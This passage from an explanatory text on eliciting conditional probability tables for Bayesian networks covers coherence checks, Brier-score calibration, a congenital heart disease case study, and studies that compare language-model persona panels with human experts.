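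All three priors have k = 2. As with earlier changes to the thin row, the choice between the first three columns matters mainly to a manager whose project has both problems. That project's chance of finishing on time is 10% without a prior and 21% with the noisy-OR prior. Reporting both figures is honest but leaves the manager to choose between them, so asking experts 3, 4 and 5 is still better.

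A prior is more useful in a table with hundreds of rows, where nobody can follow up every gap. In such a table, the prior should come from a computed table that the analyst has tested on the rows with answers, and it should rarely carry more weight than one or two experts' answers. For each row, the published table should give the number of answers, their average, the prior mean and the prior's weight, so that readers who disagree with the prior can remove it.

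## Quality control without outcomes and calibration with them

An analyst can often tell from the answers alone that the entries in a finished table contradict one another or that an expert misread a question. If the entries are consistent and the expert understood the questions, only a record of what happened can show that the entries are wrong. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of how people judge probabilities, uses the term coherence for judgements that obey the rules of probability theory and correspondence for judgements that match something independent, such as how often the event occurs.

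Quality control checks whether a table is coherent, whether the experts understood the questions and whether they would give the same answers again. Calibration is a form of correspondence, the match between probabilities and observed outcomes. A table can pass every quality control check and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Modellers without outcome data can only carry out quality control.

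### What the answers alone can reveal

| Check | What a failure suggests | An error that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Each row adds up to one | The expert judged the states separately, or slipped | 0.58 and 0.42 where the truth is 0.30 and 0.70 |
| The expected order between rows holds | A reversed answer, or a missing variable | Every entry too high by the same amount |
| Zeros and ones are meant | The expert wrote 0 for "I have never seen it" | A zero that the expert sincerely believes |
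| The experts understood the question | Different definitions, or an answer for the complement | A misunderstanding that all the experts share |
| Repeated answers agree | Guessing or fatigue | A firm but mistaken belief |
| Implied overall probabilities match known rates | At least one number is off | Errors in different rows that cancel out |

Analysts usually rescale a row that doesn't add up to one, which destroys the evidence of the error, so the original totals are worth keeping. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) notes that people who judge exclusive events one at a time reliably give probabilities that add up to more than one. A single total above one shows only that the row is inconsistent, but an average over many rows can also show miscalibration, even when the analyst hasn't seen any outcomes.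 Few other methods can do this. The true probabilities in every row add up to exactly one, so if the experts' totals average 1.14, their entries must be too high on average. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports an excess of that size for a commercial AI model that answers questions with probabilities, when researchers asked it separately about three labels of which only one could apply.

When an expert gives a probability of zero, the analyst should ask whether the outcome is impossible by definition or whether the expert has just never come across it. Once a zero is in the network, no amount of evidence can raise it.

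Before asking for any probabilities, analysts can test whether experts understand a term in the same way. Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* describes a diagnostic program that a team in Leeds built in the early 1970s. The team first checked how differently clinicians interpreted each item, dropped the items with too much variation and defined the rest precisely. When the program moved to other hospitals, clinicians there still interpreted some terms differently, which Hasman considers potentially dangerous.

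Repeating every question is impractical, but the analyst can repeat a dozen. The typical gap between an expert's two answers also helps the analyst interpret the spread between experts. After expert 5's correction, the five answers about a scope change alone have a standard deviation of 0.045. If each of the firm's experts typically moved by about 0.06 when asked again, that inconsistency alone would explain nearly all of the spread.

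Pitchforth and Mengersen add tests that rely on logic. Their example is a network that models how long passengers take to get through Australian airports. If the analyst sets the number of passengers to zero, the network should give a probability of one that the airport processes nobody. The states of each variable must also cover every possibility. A variable with the states "above twelve people" and "below twelve people" leaves out exactly twelve, so a row could add up to one and still be incomplete.

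### Contradictions and their repair

Asking for more probabilities than the network needs gives the analyst something to compare. *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* describes a network for part of a coolant pump in French nuclear plants, whose builders asked for overall probabilities as well as conditional ones. One of their examples has a cause A with three states and an effect C:

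| State of A | Probability of the state | Probability of C in that state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The expert also put the overall probability of C at 0.25. The rows imply a lower figure:

0.33 × 0.05 + 0.66 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 0.30 ≈ 0.18

The paper prints 0.183, though the exact sum is 0.1845. Suppose the expert tries to close the gap by recalculating the last row and leaving everything else alone:

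(0.25 − 0.33 × 0.05 − 0.66 × 0.25) / 0.01 = 6.85

The repair fails because state 2 applies only 1% of the time, and its row alone would have to make up the whole shortfall of 0.0655. That would require a probability above 1.

The researchers advise changing an entry with a large weight instead. Recalculating the row for state 1 gives 0.3492, which is a valid probability, but it makes state 1 worse than state 2, the opposite of what the expert said. Multiplying all three rows by 0.25/0.1845 gives 0.07, 0.34 and 0.41 and keeps the expert's order. Lowering the overall figure to 0.18 would also remove the contradiction. All three repairs produce coherent numbers, and the analyst can't tell from the arithmetic which set is closest to the truth. The researchers tend to trust overall probabilities over conditional ones, because experts find them easier to judge, and they trust records over both.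 They also take contradictions back to the experts to ask which of their numbers they trust least, which is probably more useful than any of the formulas.

Sometimes the overall figure is clearly wrong. In another of the examples, it equals the highest of the three row values, although that row applies only 1% of the time. The overall figure should be an average of the rows, weighted by how often each applies, so it must be lower than the highest value, and the researchers replace it.

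Extra questions also catch a common misreading. Experts who know the overall rate of throat cancer tend to repeat it when asked about non-smokers. If one of the firm's experts made the same mistake, giving 0.68 for lateness when the supplier fails and the overall rate of 0.29 when it does not, the two answers would imply an overall rate of 0.2 × 0.68 + 0.8 × 0.29 = 0.37, not 0.29. The corrected table gives 0.20 for projects whose supplier does not fail.

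The same arithmetic can refute a shortcut. The maintenance team reduced the 381 probabilities in its network to 69 by asking about one parent at a time. For a child C with parents A and B, it then calculated

P(C | A and B) = P(C | A) × P(C | B) / P(C)

This assumes that the two parents are independent, both overall and among cases where C happened. In the firm's corrected table, the probability of lateness is 0.676 with a failed supplier, 0.444 with a scope change and 0.293 overall. For a project with both problems, the formula gives 0.676 × 0.444 / 0.293, or about 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so the assumption can't hold in this network. Either problem partly explains a delay, so the two coincide less often among late projects than the formula requires.

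### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, works out how much can be learned about calibration from coherence. The paper concerns AI systems that answer many related questions, but the argument applies to any source of probabilities. If the answers to each question are calibrated, their averages must be coherent, so averages that break a rule of probability prove miscalibration, as the totals of 1.14 did.

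A contradiction in a single case does not show that an expert is miscalibrated. An expert could give 0 or 1 for an event that happens half the time, and always be right, but always give 0.5 for the event's complement. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, yet they add up to 0.5 or 1.5 every time. A worse problem for a modeller is that an expert whose answers always obey the rules of probability will pass every coherence check, even if the answers have little to do with reality. Kato therefore treats a clean result as "not refuted", never as "calibrated".

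Coherence is a weak indicator of how accurate a person's estimates are. Zhu and colleagues asked 268 people, from novices to serious poker players, how often three cards dealt from a pack would form particular patterns, and asked matching questions about coloured balls in an urn. They measured incoherence by how far a person's answers about three mutually exclusive events were from adding up to one, and inaccuracy by the distance from the true frequencies. They took the two measures from different questions, because measures taken from the same answers would be correlated automatically. Of the 90 correlations, 68 were significantly positive and none was significantly negative. Earlier studies of doctors and economists had found no link, and Zhu and colleagues argue that some of those studies were too weak to detect one.

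If an expert often contradicts themselves, their other rows are therefore worth checking too. However, poker hands have exact probabilities that a careful person can approach by reasoning, and most table entries don't. Zhu and colleagues also cite a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens. But the proof doesn't show that every repair improves accuracy, and it gives no reason to prefer easy repairs.

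Checking whether probabilities change in the expected direction gives only weak evidence that a network's tables are accurate. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) describes a network that models customers' intention to use Ayurvedic care, with tables from a language model. The researchers derived eleven expectations from psychological theory, such as higher intention among people with more confidence in their own abilities, and seven held. They conclude that this would be impossible if the tables were random or systematically biased. But if each direction were a coin toss, seven or more of eleven would hold about 27% of the time, and a bias that raised every entry by 0.10 would not change any of the directions.

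Approval by the experts who supplied the numbers is even weaker evidence of quality. Pitchforth and Mengersen observe that experts very rarely disagree with their own judgement, and recommend keeping some experts out of the elicitation so that they can review the result. Alternatively, the analyst can show reviewers several plausible versions of a table and ask them to identify the real one. If they can't, the table doesn't capture much that is specific to the subject.

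### Scoring a table against outcomes

Calibration needs records in which the parents' states and the child's outcome are both known. Among all the events to which the table gives a probability of about 0.7, about 70% should happen. The Brier score turns this comparison into a number. For one question, let p be the stated probability of each state, and let e be 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for the others. Then

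B = ½ × sum over states of (e − p)²

The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. In an example by Spiegelhalter and colleagues, the table for babies with aortic stenosis gives a probability of 0.954 that the main problem is heart failure and 0.046 that it is a heart murmur without symptoms. For a baby with only a murmur, the score is ½ × (0.954² + 0.954²) = 0.91. For a baby with heart failure, it would be 0.002.

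Because the score squares the differences, an expert gets the lowest expected penalty by answering honestly. If it added up absolute differences instead, an expert who believed a yes/no event had a probability of 0.7 would do better by answering 1, since the expected difference would be 0.30 for that answer and 0.42 for 0.7.

A single Brier score mixes the expert's skill with the difficulty of the question, so analysts split it:

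Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the frequencies observed for them, so 0 is perfect. Resolution measures how far those frequencies differ from the overall rate, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall rate. Calibrated answers can still be useless. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), which describes an experiment on classifying cells, points out that someone who answers 50% every time, when half the cells are of the type in question, scores 0 on both reliability and resolution.

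The same is true of a forecaster who gives the firm 0.29 for every project. That forecaster's Brier score would be 0.207. If the four rows of the corrected table (0.14, 0.58, 0.33 and 0.90) were exactly right, the score would be 0.160, and all the improvement would come from resolution.

The Brier score can also hide a bad row. Suppose the table gives a project with both problems a 0.90 probability of finishing late, but the true probability is 0.70. Only 6% of projects fall into that row, so the error adds just 0.0024 to the score. An analyst who judged the table by its Brier score would miss the error, but a manager with such a project would be told that the chance of finishing on time is 10% when it is 30%.

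### Three heart specialists and 200 babies

Spiegelhalter and colleagues (1989) scored a large set of elicited probabilities in this way. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London received about 200 newborns a year with suspected congenital heart disease, and wanted a system to help its doctors diagnose them by telephone before they travelled. The system would cover 27 diseases and 24 questions, each question with two to five possible answers. Three heart specialists estimated how often each answer would occur for each disease, which made 37 independent probabilities per disease and 999 in all. The specialists gave one agreed range for each probability, so their initial disagreement is unknown.

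The researchers then collected 200 new cases on a standard form, and the hospital later confirmed each baby's diagnosis. They used the midpoint of each range and rescaled the midpoints that did not add up to one. The mean Brier score over 3944 questions was 0.12, and the averages for individual diseases ranged from 0.08 to 0.22.

The specialists were reliable on the whole. Of 297 events to which they gave a probability between 41% and 50%, 131 happened, or 44%. Their main fault was giving probabilities that were too extreme. They gave a probability of zero to 3210 events, and 74 of these happened. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so any one of those 74 would have made the total infinite.

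Two diseases show the best and worst of their judgement. Hypoplastic left heart is a severe defect, and the comparison group had heart disease that did not need urgent treatment. The question was what the baby's main problem was:

| Main problem | Hypoplastic left heart, specialists | 20 babies | Non-urgent disease, specialists | 21 babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyanosis (blue skin) | 5–10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
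| Heart failure | 90–95% | 90% | 0% | 24% |
| Murmur without symptoms | 1–2% | 0% | 100% | 52% |
| Irregular heartbeat | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |

For ten of the 21 babies with non-urgent disease, the main problem was one that the specialists had ruled out. This row of the table accounts for ten of the 74 surprises, and a network containing it would have excluded the correct diagnosis for all ten babies.

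Checking the answers alone would not have revealed the fault, because the row adds up to exactly 100% and three specialists had agreed on it. The midpoints for hypoplastic left heart, which turned out to be accurate, add up to 101.5% and needed rescaling, so a reviewer judging only by coherence would have preferred the faulty row.

The researchers separated the difficulty of a question from the specialists' errors by a slightly different split of the Brier score. They calculated the score that the specialists could expect if their probabilities were exactly right, and treated the remainder as unreliability:

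expected score = ½ × (1 − sum of p²)

unreliability = sum of p² − probability given to the state that occurred

When the average unreliability is positive, the probabilities are too extreme. Applying the formulas to the published ranges and counts gives, after rounding:

| Disease and question | Brier score | Expected if right | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypoplastic left heart, main problem | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
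| Hypoplastic left heart, grunting | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Non-urgent disease, main problem | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |

The specialists' estimate of 35% for grunting and their estimates for the main problem are all accurate, but the grunting estimate gets a much worse Brier score because a sign that appears in a third of babies is hard to predict in any one baby. The researchers plotted the two parts of the score for every disease and question to see where to question the specialists again. For example, answers about the lungs' appearance on a chest X-ray varied widely within diseases, and the specialists had estimated this variation poorly.

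The errors are harder to interpret because the specialists had in mind what they would find at their own hospital, while the forms recorded what the referring doctor described over the telephone. Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of the overconfidence, and planned to repeat the comparison with findings from the hospital. If they are right, the specialists gave good estimates for hospital findings, but the table was still wrong for a system meant for telephone calls.

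When the Leeds team replaced probabilities from patient records with clinicians' estimates, its program's diagnoses became significantly worse, and the team concluded that it still needed large surveys of patients. Spiegelhalter and colleagues reply that this study compared only the final diagnoses and did not identify which kinds of errors the clinicians had made. They also suggest that doctors have studied the signs of congenital heart disease more carefully than those of abdominal pain. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that good calibration in one field is a poor guide to calibration in another.

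### Why most rows go untested

A sample of 200 babies was too small to test individual rows of the probability tables. The 27 diseases had an average of about seven babies each, and only four babies had aortic stenosis. Of the 19 babies with hypoplastic left heart, seven grunted (37%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points). This is consistent with the specialists' estimate of 35%, but also with 20% or 50%.

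To estimate a probability p with a chosen standard error, an analyst needs about

n = p(1 − p) / (standard error)²

cases in that row. This is the formula that converts an expert's range into imagined cases, here applied to real ones. For a probability near 0.3 and a standard error of 0.05, it gives 0.21 / 0.0025 = 84 cases. If the row's combination of parent states occurs 6% of the time, collecting 84 of them takes 1400 cases overall. The firm's rows would need the following numbers of finished projects, assuming that the table's estimates are about right:

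| Row | Estimate | Share of projects | Cases needed in the row | Projects needed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.14 | 56% | 48 | 90 |
| Supplier fails | 0.58 | 14% | 97 | 700 |
| Scope changes | 0.33 | 24% | 88 | 370 |
| Both problems | 0.90 | 6% | 36 | 600 |

A firm that finishes 16 projects a year would need almost 40 years to collect enough cases for the last row, and nearly 90 if the true probability in that row were 0.30. Its suppliers and managers would have changed several times by then. A standard error of 0.05 would also still leave a 95% interval about 0.20 wide.

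Large errors take fewer projects to find. Suppose another panel had filled in the table with 0.24, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.80. Its overall probability of lateness would be 0.294, against 0.293 for the firm's own table. Both tables respect the expected order, have rows that add up to one, and would match a record of 24 late projects out of 80. But in the firm's table a supplier failure alone quadruples the risk of a delay, while in the other panel's it raises the risk only from 0.24 to 0.30. About 20 projects in which only the supplier failed would usually be enough to tell 0.58 from 0.30, and the firm could collect those from about 140 projects.

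Spiegelhalter and colleagues dealt with the shortage of cases by grouping events from all the rows according to their stated probability. This tests whether events to which the specialists gave a 45% probability happen 45% of the time on average, and it needs far fewer cases than checking each row separately. However, errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a group.

Sometimes no outcomes exist. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts flood models, which analysts can check against flood records, with models of catastrophic AI risk, which are meant to prevent the events that would test them. Participants in the workshop behind the paper proposed measuring how stable a model's results are when its inputs change, while accepting that a stable model may still be wrong. They also suggested testing single components. For instance, a controlled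 trial can measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, even if nobody can observe the final harm. Similarly, in other networks, a modeller who can't test the whole table may be able to test the one or two rows that matter most to a decision.

### Agreement, pooling and seed questions

The specialists' agreement on 0% for heart failure in non-urgent disease is another case where agreement did not indicate accuracy. Pooling and priors also make a table look more settled than the evidence behind it. For a project with both problems, expert 1 gave 0.95 and expert 2 gave 0.85. If the firm combines each answer with the regression's 0.81, giving the prior the same weight as one expert's answer, they become 0.88 and 0.83. This halves the gap, although nobody has learnt anything about such projects. A plain average hides the gap completely. The analyst should record the spread of the original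 answers before any discussion, pooling or smoothing, because no one can recover it from the finished table.

Processing a table can also guarantee that it passes the other checks. Rescaled rows always add up to one, and noisy-OR, which usually assumes that each cause can only add to the risk, always produces the expected order. Running the checks after such processing therefore tests the software rather than the expert's estimates. When outcomes arrive, it is worth scoring the table with and without its prior, because Rohmer cites work in which prior knowledge reduced the fit between a table and the data.

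Cooke's model weights experts by their answers to seed questions, which are checked against known outcomes. This tests the experts but does not calibrate the table. Someone who knows how many of the firm's projects finished late between 2019 and 2023 may never have seen a project with both problems, so a high score on the first subject is at best indirect evidence about the second. A table built from well-calibrated experts can still contain rows that none of them could judge.

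### What to report

*Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks* (2013) advises evaluators to look for problems on which a network fails rather than showcase the network. A phrase such as "validated by experts" makes showcasing easy, because it may mean only that the experts approved their own numbers. A report on a table should therefore present its evidence under two headings.

Evidence from the answers:

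- For each row, how many experts answered, with the lowest and highest answers and the standard deviation, before and after any discussion.
- Each row's total before rescaling.
- Which expected orderings failed, and whether the experts had agreed on the order before they answered.
- Every 0 and 1, marked as a matter of definition or of judgement.
- How many questions the analyst repeated, and the typical gap between the two answers.
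- The overall probabilities that the rows imply, next to the experts' own figures and any known rates.
- Every change between the raw answers and the final entries, including the prior's mean and weight.
- Who reviewed the table, and whether they had helped to fill it in.

Evidence from outcomes:

- The number of cases in each row, including the rows with none.
- Where the cases came from, and whether the records define each variable as the experts did.
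- Whether anyone used the same cases to fill in or correct the table.
- The Brier score and its parts, next to the score for giving the overall rate every time.
- For each band of stated probabilities, the number of events and the share that happened, with zeros in a band of their own.
- Scores on seed questions, labelled as tests of the experts.

For many expert-built tables, the second list will be empty. *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (2020) recommends that modellers who have not validated a network say so and list validation as future work. One sentence stating that nobody has yet compared these probabilities with outcomes is enough.

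## Language models in place of human experts

If the firm cannot get experts 3, 4 and 5 to answer, it could ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. A model fills in all four rows in seconds, including the hard one. Some analysts ask one model directly, while others build a panel by giving the same model several personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary specialists or customers.

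The main attraction of language models is that they save time and money. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months. They asked five personas of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the questions that SaferAI had asked its nine ransomware experts, which took about 11 minutes and cost $11. An analyst can also reword a question and ask it again, keep an exact record of every prompt, and rerun the study when new evidence arrives.

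A language model's answers may be unreliable for three reasons. Its knowledge comes from its training text, which contains nothing about the firm's own suppliers. That text may also have included the answers to a test, in which case a good score shows only that the model memorized them. Finally, all the personas of one model share its mistakes.

### Eighty published networks

In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) made the first sizeable comparison of language models' conditional probability tables with published ones. They gave eight models the arrows and a description of each variable for 80 networks from a public collection, on subjects from medicine to finance, and asked for every row of the probability tables. Seven of the eight models did better when asked about one state at a time,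 with the answers then rescaled, than when asked for a whole row at once.

The researchers measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the published network, weighting each row by the probability of its combination of parent states. Mistakes in rare rows therefore add little to the measured error, as with the Brier score. The trends were the same with an unweighted average over the rows.

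All five models without extended reasoning did better than a table that gives every state the same probability. Such a table is easy to beat, however, since in the firm's example it would put the chance of lateness at 0.50 both for a project with no problems and for one with two. When random names replaced the variable names, the models did barely better than random numbers, so they were drawing on the content of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, did worse than their simpler counterparts.

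Nafar and colleagues then used the model's figures as a Dirichlet prior with a pseudo-count of α and updated it with cases sampled from the published network. This prior beat a uniform prior of the same weight at every sample size, most clearly with 3 to 30 cases for the whole network. With 10,000 cases, the raw frequencies were best.

The weight they chose explains much of this. They set α to 1 divided by the number of cases, so with 30 cases the model's estimate counts as a thirtieth of a case. A row with a single case gets 97% of its estimate from that case, and a row with none gets the model's figure unchanged. The model therefore helps mainly by filling empty rows and keeping zeros out of the others. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the model's estimates deserve as much weight as even one expert's.

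The researchers also used the tables to classify real records in nine datasets, for example predicting whether Titanic passengers survived. When a program had learnt the arrows from the data and ten records were used to fill in the tables, the average macro F₁ score (1 is perfect) was 0.63 from the records alone and 0.70 with GPT-4o's prior. Someone with only ten records could not expect the same gain, because the researchers had used the full training data to draw the arrows and the unused records to choose α.

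In these tests α was usually half the number of records, which gives the prior at least a third of the weight in every row. With the full training data, this lowered scores where the records were already sufficient, on one dataset from 1.00 to 0.93. The average for the simpler of the two network designs still rose from 0.70 to 0.73, but without the Titanic dataset it fell from 0.77 to 0.75.

The networks in the study are public, so the models may have been trained on them, as Nafar and colleagues acknowledge. The collection also includes tables that experts filled in and tables that researchers made up for demonstration, so a low error sometimes means only that a model's estimates match another opinion. Nafar and colleagues say that outperforming a uniform table does not qualify a model for safety-critical work, where its figures should be no more than a first estimate. *ANCHOR* (2026), which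 describes a system for choosing between two hypotheses, is less cautious and cites this study as grounds for asking a model directly for a network's conditional probabilities without using data.

### A hundred simulated customers

The Ayurvedic care network, whose eleven theoretical expectations were described earlier, is the largest example of the panel method. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to invent 100 Indian customers, among them a 48-year-old housewife from Uttar Pradesh and a software engineer from Bengaluru. The network has eight variables and 86 rows. Each persona answered for each row, which took 8,600 calls to the model, plus one to create the personas. The survey took two hours and cost about $6.

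For each entry, the researchers dropped the ten highest and ten lowest answers, averaged the other 80 and rescaled the row. They chose this trimmed mean to remove wild answers, but if the personas really represented customers, some of the extreme answers would come from customers with unusual views. If 90 personas put a probability at 0.05 and ten put it at 0.60, the plain average is 0.105, but the trimmed mean is 0.05 because all ten of the higher answers are dropped.

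The team then drew 100,000 artificial customers from the finished network and re-estimated the tables from them, a step it calls refinement. This adds sampling error but no information, because the artificial customers come from the tables being re-estimated. The error is negligible in common rows but about 0.10 for an entry near 0.50 in a row with 25 artificial customers.

Besides the eleven expectations, the only check on the numbers was a manual review, in which they were judged plausible. The researchers call the lack of real-world validation the most basic limitation and suggest using a human survey as a benchmark.

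*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared personas from three families of language models with respondents to three American surveys. The personas' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as the respondents', and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. The same fault in a conditional probability table would make the probabilities differ too much between rows. In the Ayurvedic network, the probability of a high intention to see a practitioner rises from 0.28 among people with little confidence in their own abilities to 0.84 among those with a lot. A survey of real customers might find a much smaller difference.

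The usual ways of making the panel more varied, such as more random output or longer life stories, mostly added noise. With one model family, they cut the agreement between answers given ten days apart to between 33% and 59% of the human level. These methods therefore reduce repeatability, one of the main arguments for using models.

### Two tests for an estimator nobody can check

Most elicited probabilities have no known answer, so Lorenz and Fritz test a panel against two conditions that any reliable estimator must meet. The first is accuracy on proxy tasks, which are similar questions with known answers. The second is sensitivity to evidence, meaning that relevant information should improve the estimates and removing it should make them worse. Failing either condition rules the panel out, but meeting both does not show that it is reliable.

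Their proxy tasks came from three benchmarks that measure how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity problems. The researchers hid one result at a time and asked five personas to estimate it from the others. For GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true success rates, depending on the benchmark. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the visible results.

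The BountyBench correlation is inflated because agents do far better at patching software than at finding its flaws. Guessing the average for each type of task is enough to give a correlation of 0.79. Within a type of task, the panels' correlation was 0.71. The other two benchmarks have no such groups, so this problem doesn't affect their correlations.

Memorization does not seem to explain the results. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models for scores on one benchmark without showing them the other agents' results, the errors were about three to four times as large. The models also did nearly as well on agents whose scores appeared after the models' training data ended.

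The panels' estimates of their own uncertainty were much worse. The personas' ranges of plausible values contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as confidence intervals.

To test sensitivity, they hid the names of the agents, the description of the benchmark, or both. The correlation was −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another with both hidden, and 0.97 and 0.92 with both visible. Nearly all the improvement came from the names, so the models were relying on prior information about other AI systems. A firm asking about its own projects could not count on the models having such information.

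The condition also barely constrains how far an estimate should move. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study in which experts had forecast how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level, then added observations made after the original study. Each ice sheet had departed from its earlier trend by only 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres. GPT-5.1's median for the year 2300 under high warming fell from 1178 to 941 millimetres. A lower estimate may be right, but nothing shows that it should have fallen by 237 millimetres, and Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that it should.

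Like Cooke's seed questions, proxy tasks test the estimator on a different subject from the one the table covers. Predicting a benchmark score from 19 similar scores is also easier than judging how often a real attack succeeds.

### One question, two readings

When Lorenz and Fritz compared their panels with SaferAI's human experts, the largest puzzle was the ransom amount. The information sheet gave a payment rate of 30% and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who paid. The quantity to estimate was the average ransom across all successful attacks, which could mean the average among victims who paid, $550,000, or the average including victims who paid nothing, 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000.

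The human experts all took the question to mean the amount conditional on payment. Four of the five personas in each model's panel took it differently, so their estimates for the weakest AI system were around $180,000. The researchers found the cause in the models' reasoning records. Opus 4.1's records mentioned the calculation behind the lower estimates, but its written explanations did not. After the researchers reworded the question to say that the amount was conditional on payment, every persona's estimate for the weakest system was within 6% of $550,000.

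The models arguably followed the question's wording more closely, while the humans' answers were closer to what the network needed. An analyst who multiplied the personas' $165,000 by the payment rate elsewhere in the network would have counted non-payers twice. This error would have come from a condition the question left unstated, which rerunning the panel exposed within minutes. Testing draft questions on a language model before an expert workshop therefore seems worthwhile, even if the analyst would not use its numbers.

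The second round made Opus 4.1's results worse. Its one persona with the conditional reading had estimated $575,000. After a summary showed that the other estimates were much lower, the persona dropped its estimate to $275,000, which fits neither reading.

### Simulated experts next to human ones

SaferAI compared estimates from its nine human experts with those from five cybersecurity personas simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the probabilities in the ransomware network, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, they were up to 70% lower. Multiplying through the network compounded these differences, so the human estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated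 one.

This pattern is encouraging for conditional probability tables, which contain only probabilities. But it may arise partly because probabilities are bounded and because SaferAI gave everyone a baseline to adjust.

Lorenz and Fritz's panels also followed the human medians on probabilities but diverged from them on quantities, in a direction that depended on the model. The baseline was ten criminal groups. For the most capable AI system, the human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175. The two models' written reasons mentioned the same limits on crime and did not explain the gap. The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they used the same human panel and Fritz is also an author of the SaferAI report.

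The prompts stated that an AI system able to solve a given task could also solve all the easier ones, so estimates of how much it helps an attacker should never fall as the tasks get harder. The simulated estimates broke this rule more often than the human ones did. The researchers point out that the human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have made their estimates more consistent.

The models' narrower uncertainty ranges also distorted the risk totals. Human ranges widened as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while the models' ranges showed no clear pattern. In some of the eight scenarios without a human panel, the models received a wide, lopsided baseline range and returned a narrower, more symmetrical one. This removed the high values that had raised the average, and the total risk in two scenarios came out lower with AI than without it. An analyst who feeds simulated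 ranges into a network could get a similar bias even if every best guess is right.

### Why five personas are not five experts

Personas run on the same model and differ only in a few lines of the prompt. If the model is wrong about a row of the table, the personas will usually all be wrong in the same direction, so averaging their estimates cancels little of the error.

Suppose that a model's typical error on a row is 0.05 whatever its persona, and that changing the persona moves the answer by about 0.02. The shared error remains however many personas the analyst adds:

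| Personas | Typical error of their average | Error that their spread suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | – |
| 5 | 0.051 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.002 |

The correlation between any two personas' errors is 0.86 here, so by the formula for the effective number of experts, a hundred personas are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The small spread of their answers measures the effect of the persona descriptions and gives almost no information about how far the answers are from the truth.

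Lorenz and Fritz's measurements are consistent with this. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas received a summary of one another's answers, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. Replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panel's averages by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. In the study they were repeating, two panels of human experts had differed by 16.6 points.

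*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) similarly found that security professionals gave varied and sometimes contradictory survey answers, while models converged on moderate, generic views even with distinct personas. The models' answers also changed little from one survey year to the next when the humans' answers shifted. The voters simulated by Bang and colleagues had the opposite problem, because party explained too much of their answers. Personas thus seem to exaggerate differences that match well-known stereotypes and miss those that come from experience, which are the ones an analyst wants from experts.

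SaferAI used a single round because a second did not improve its simulated estimates. For a multi-round panel, Lorenz and Fritz consider the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models better signs of uncertainty than the final spread. However, different models share much of their training text, and four out of five personas from each of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 interpreted the ransom question the same way.

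### How current the evidence is

| Study | Models | Dates of the models | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nafar and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3 and five others | July 2024 to May 2025 | Published tables |
| *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | Expectations from theory |
| *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Nine human experts |
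| Lorenz and Fritz | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and three open models | April 2025 to early 2026 | Benchmark scores and three expert studies |

The only direct comparison with published tables therefore uses models that are at least a year and a half old, and newer ones may well do better. Lorenz and Fritz found that two open models from early 2026, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, matched GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 on the proxy tasks. Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, was clearly worse on one benchmark, with a correlation of 0.74. But a better model would not remove every objection, because its personas would still share one set of errors.

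### Reservations, and a smaller role

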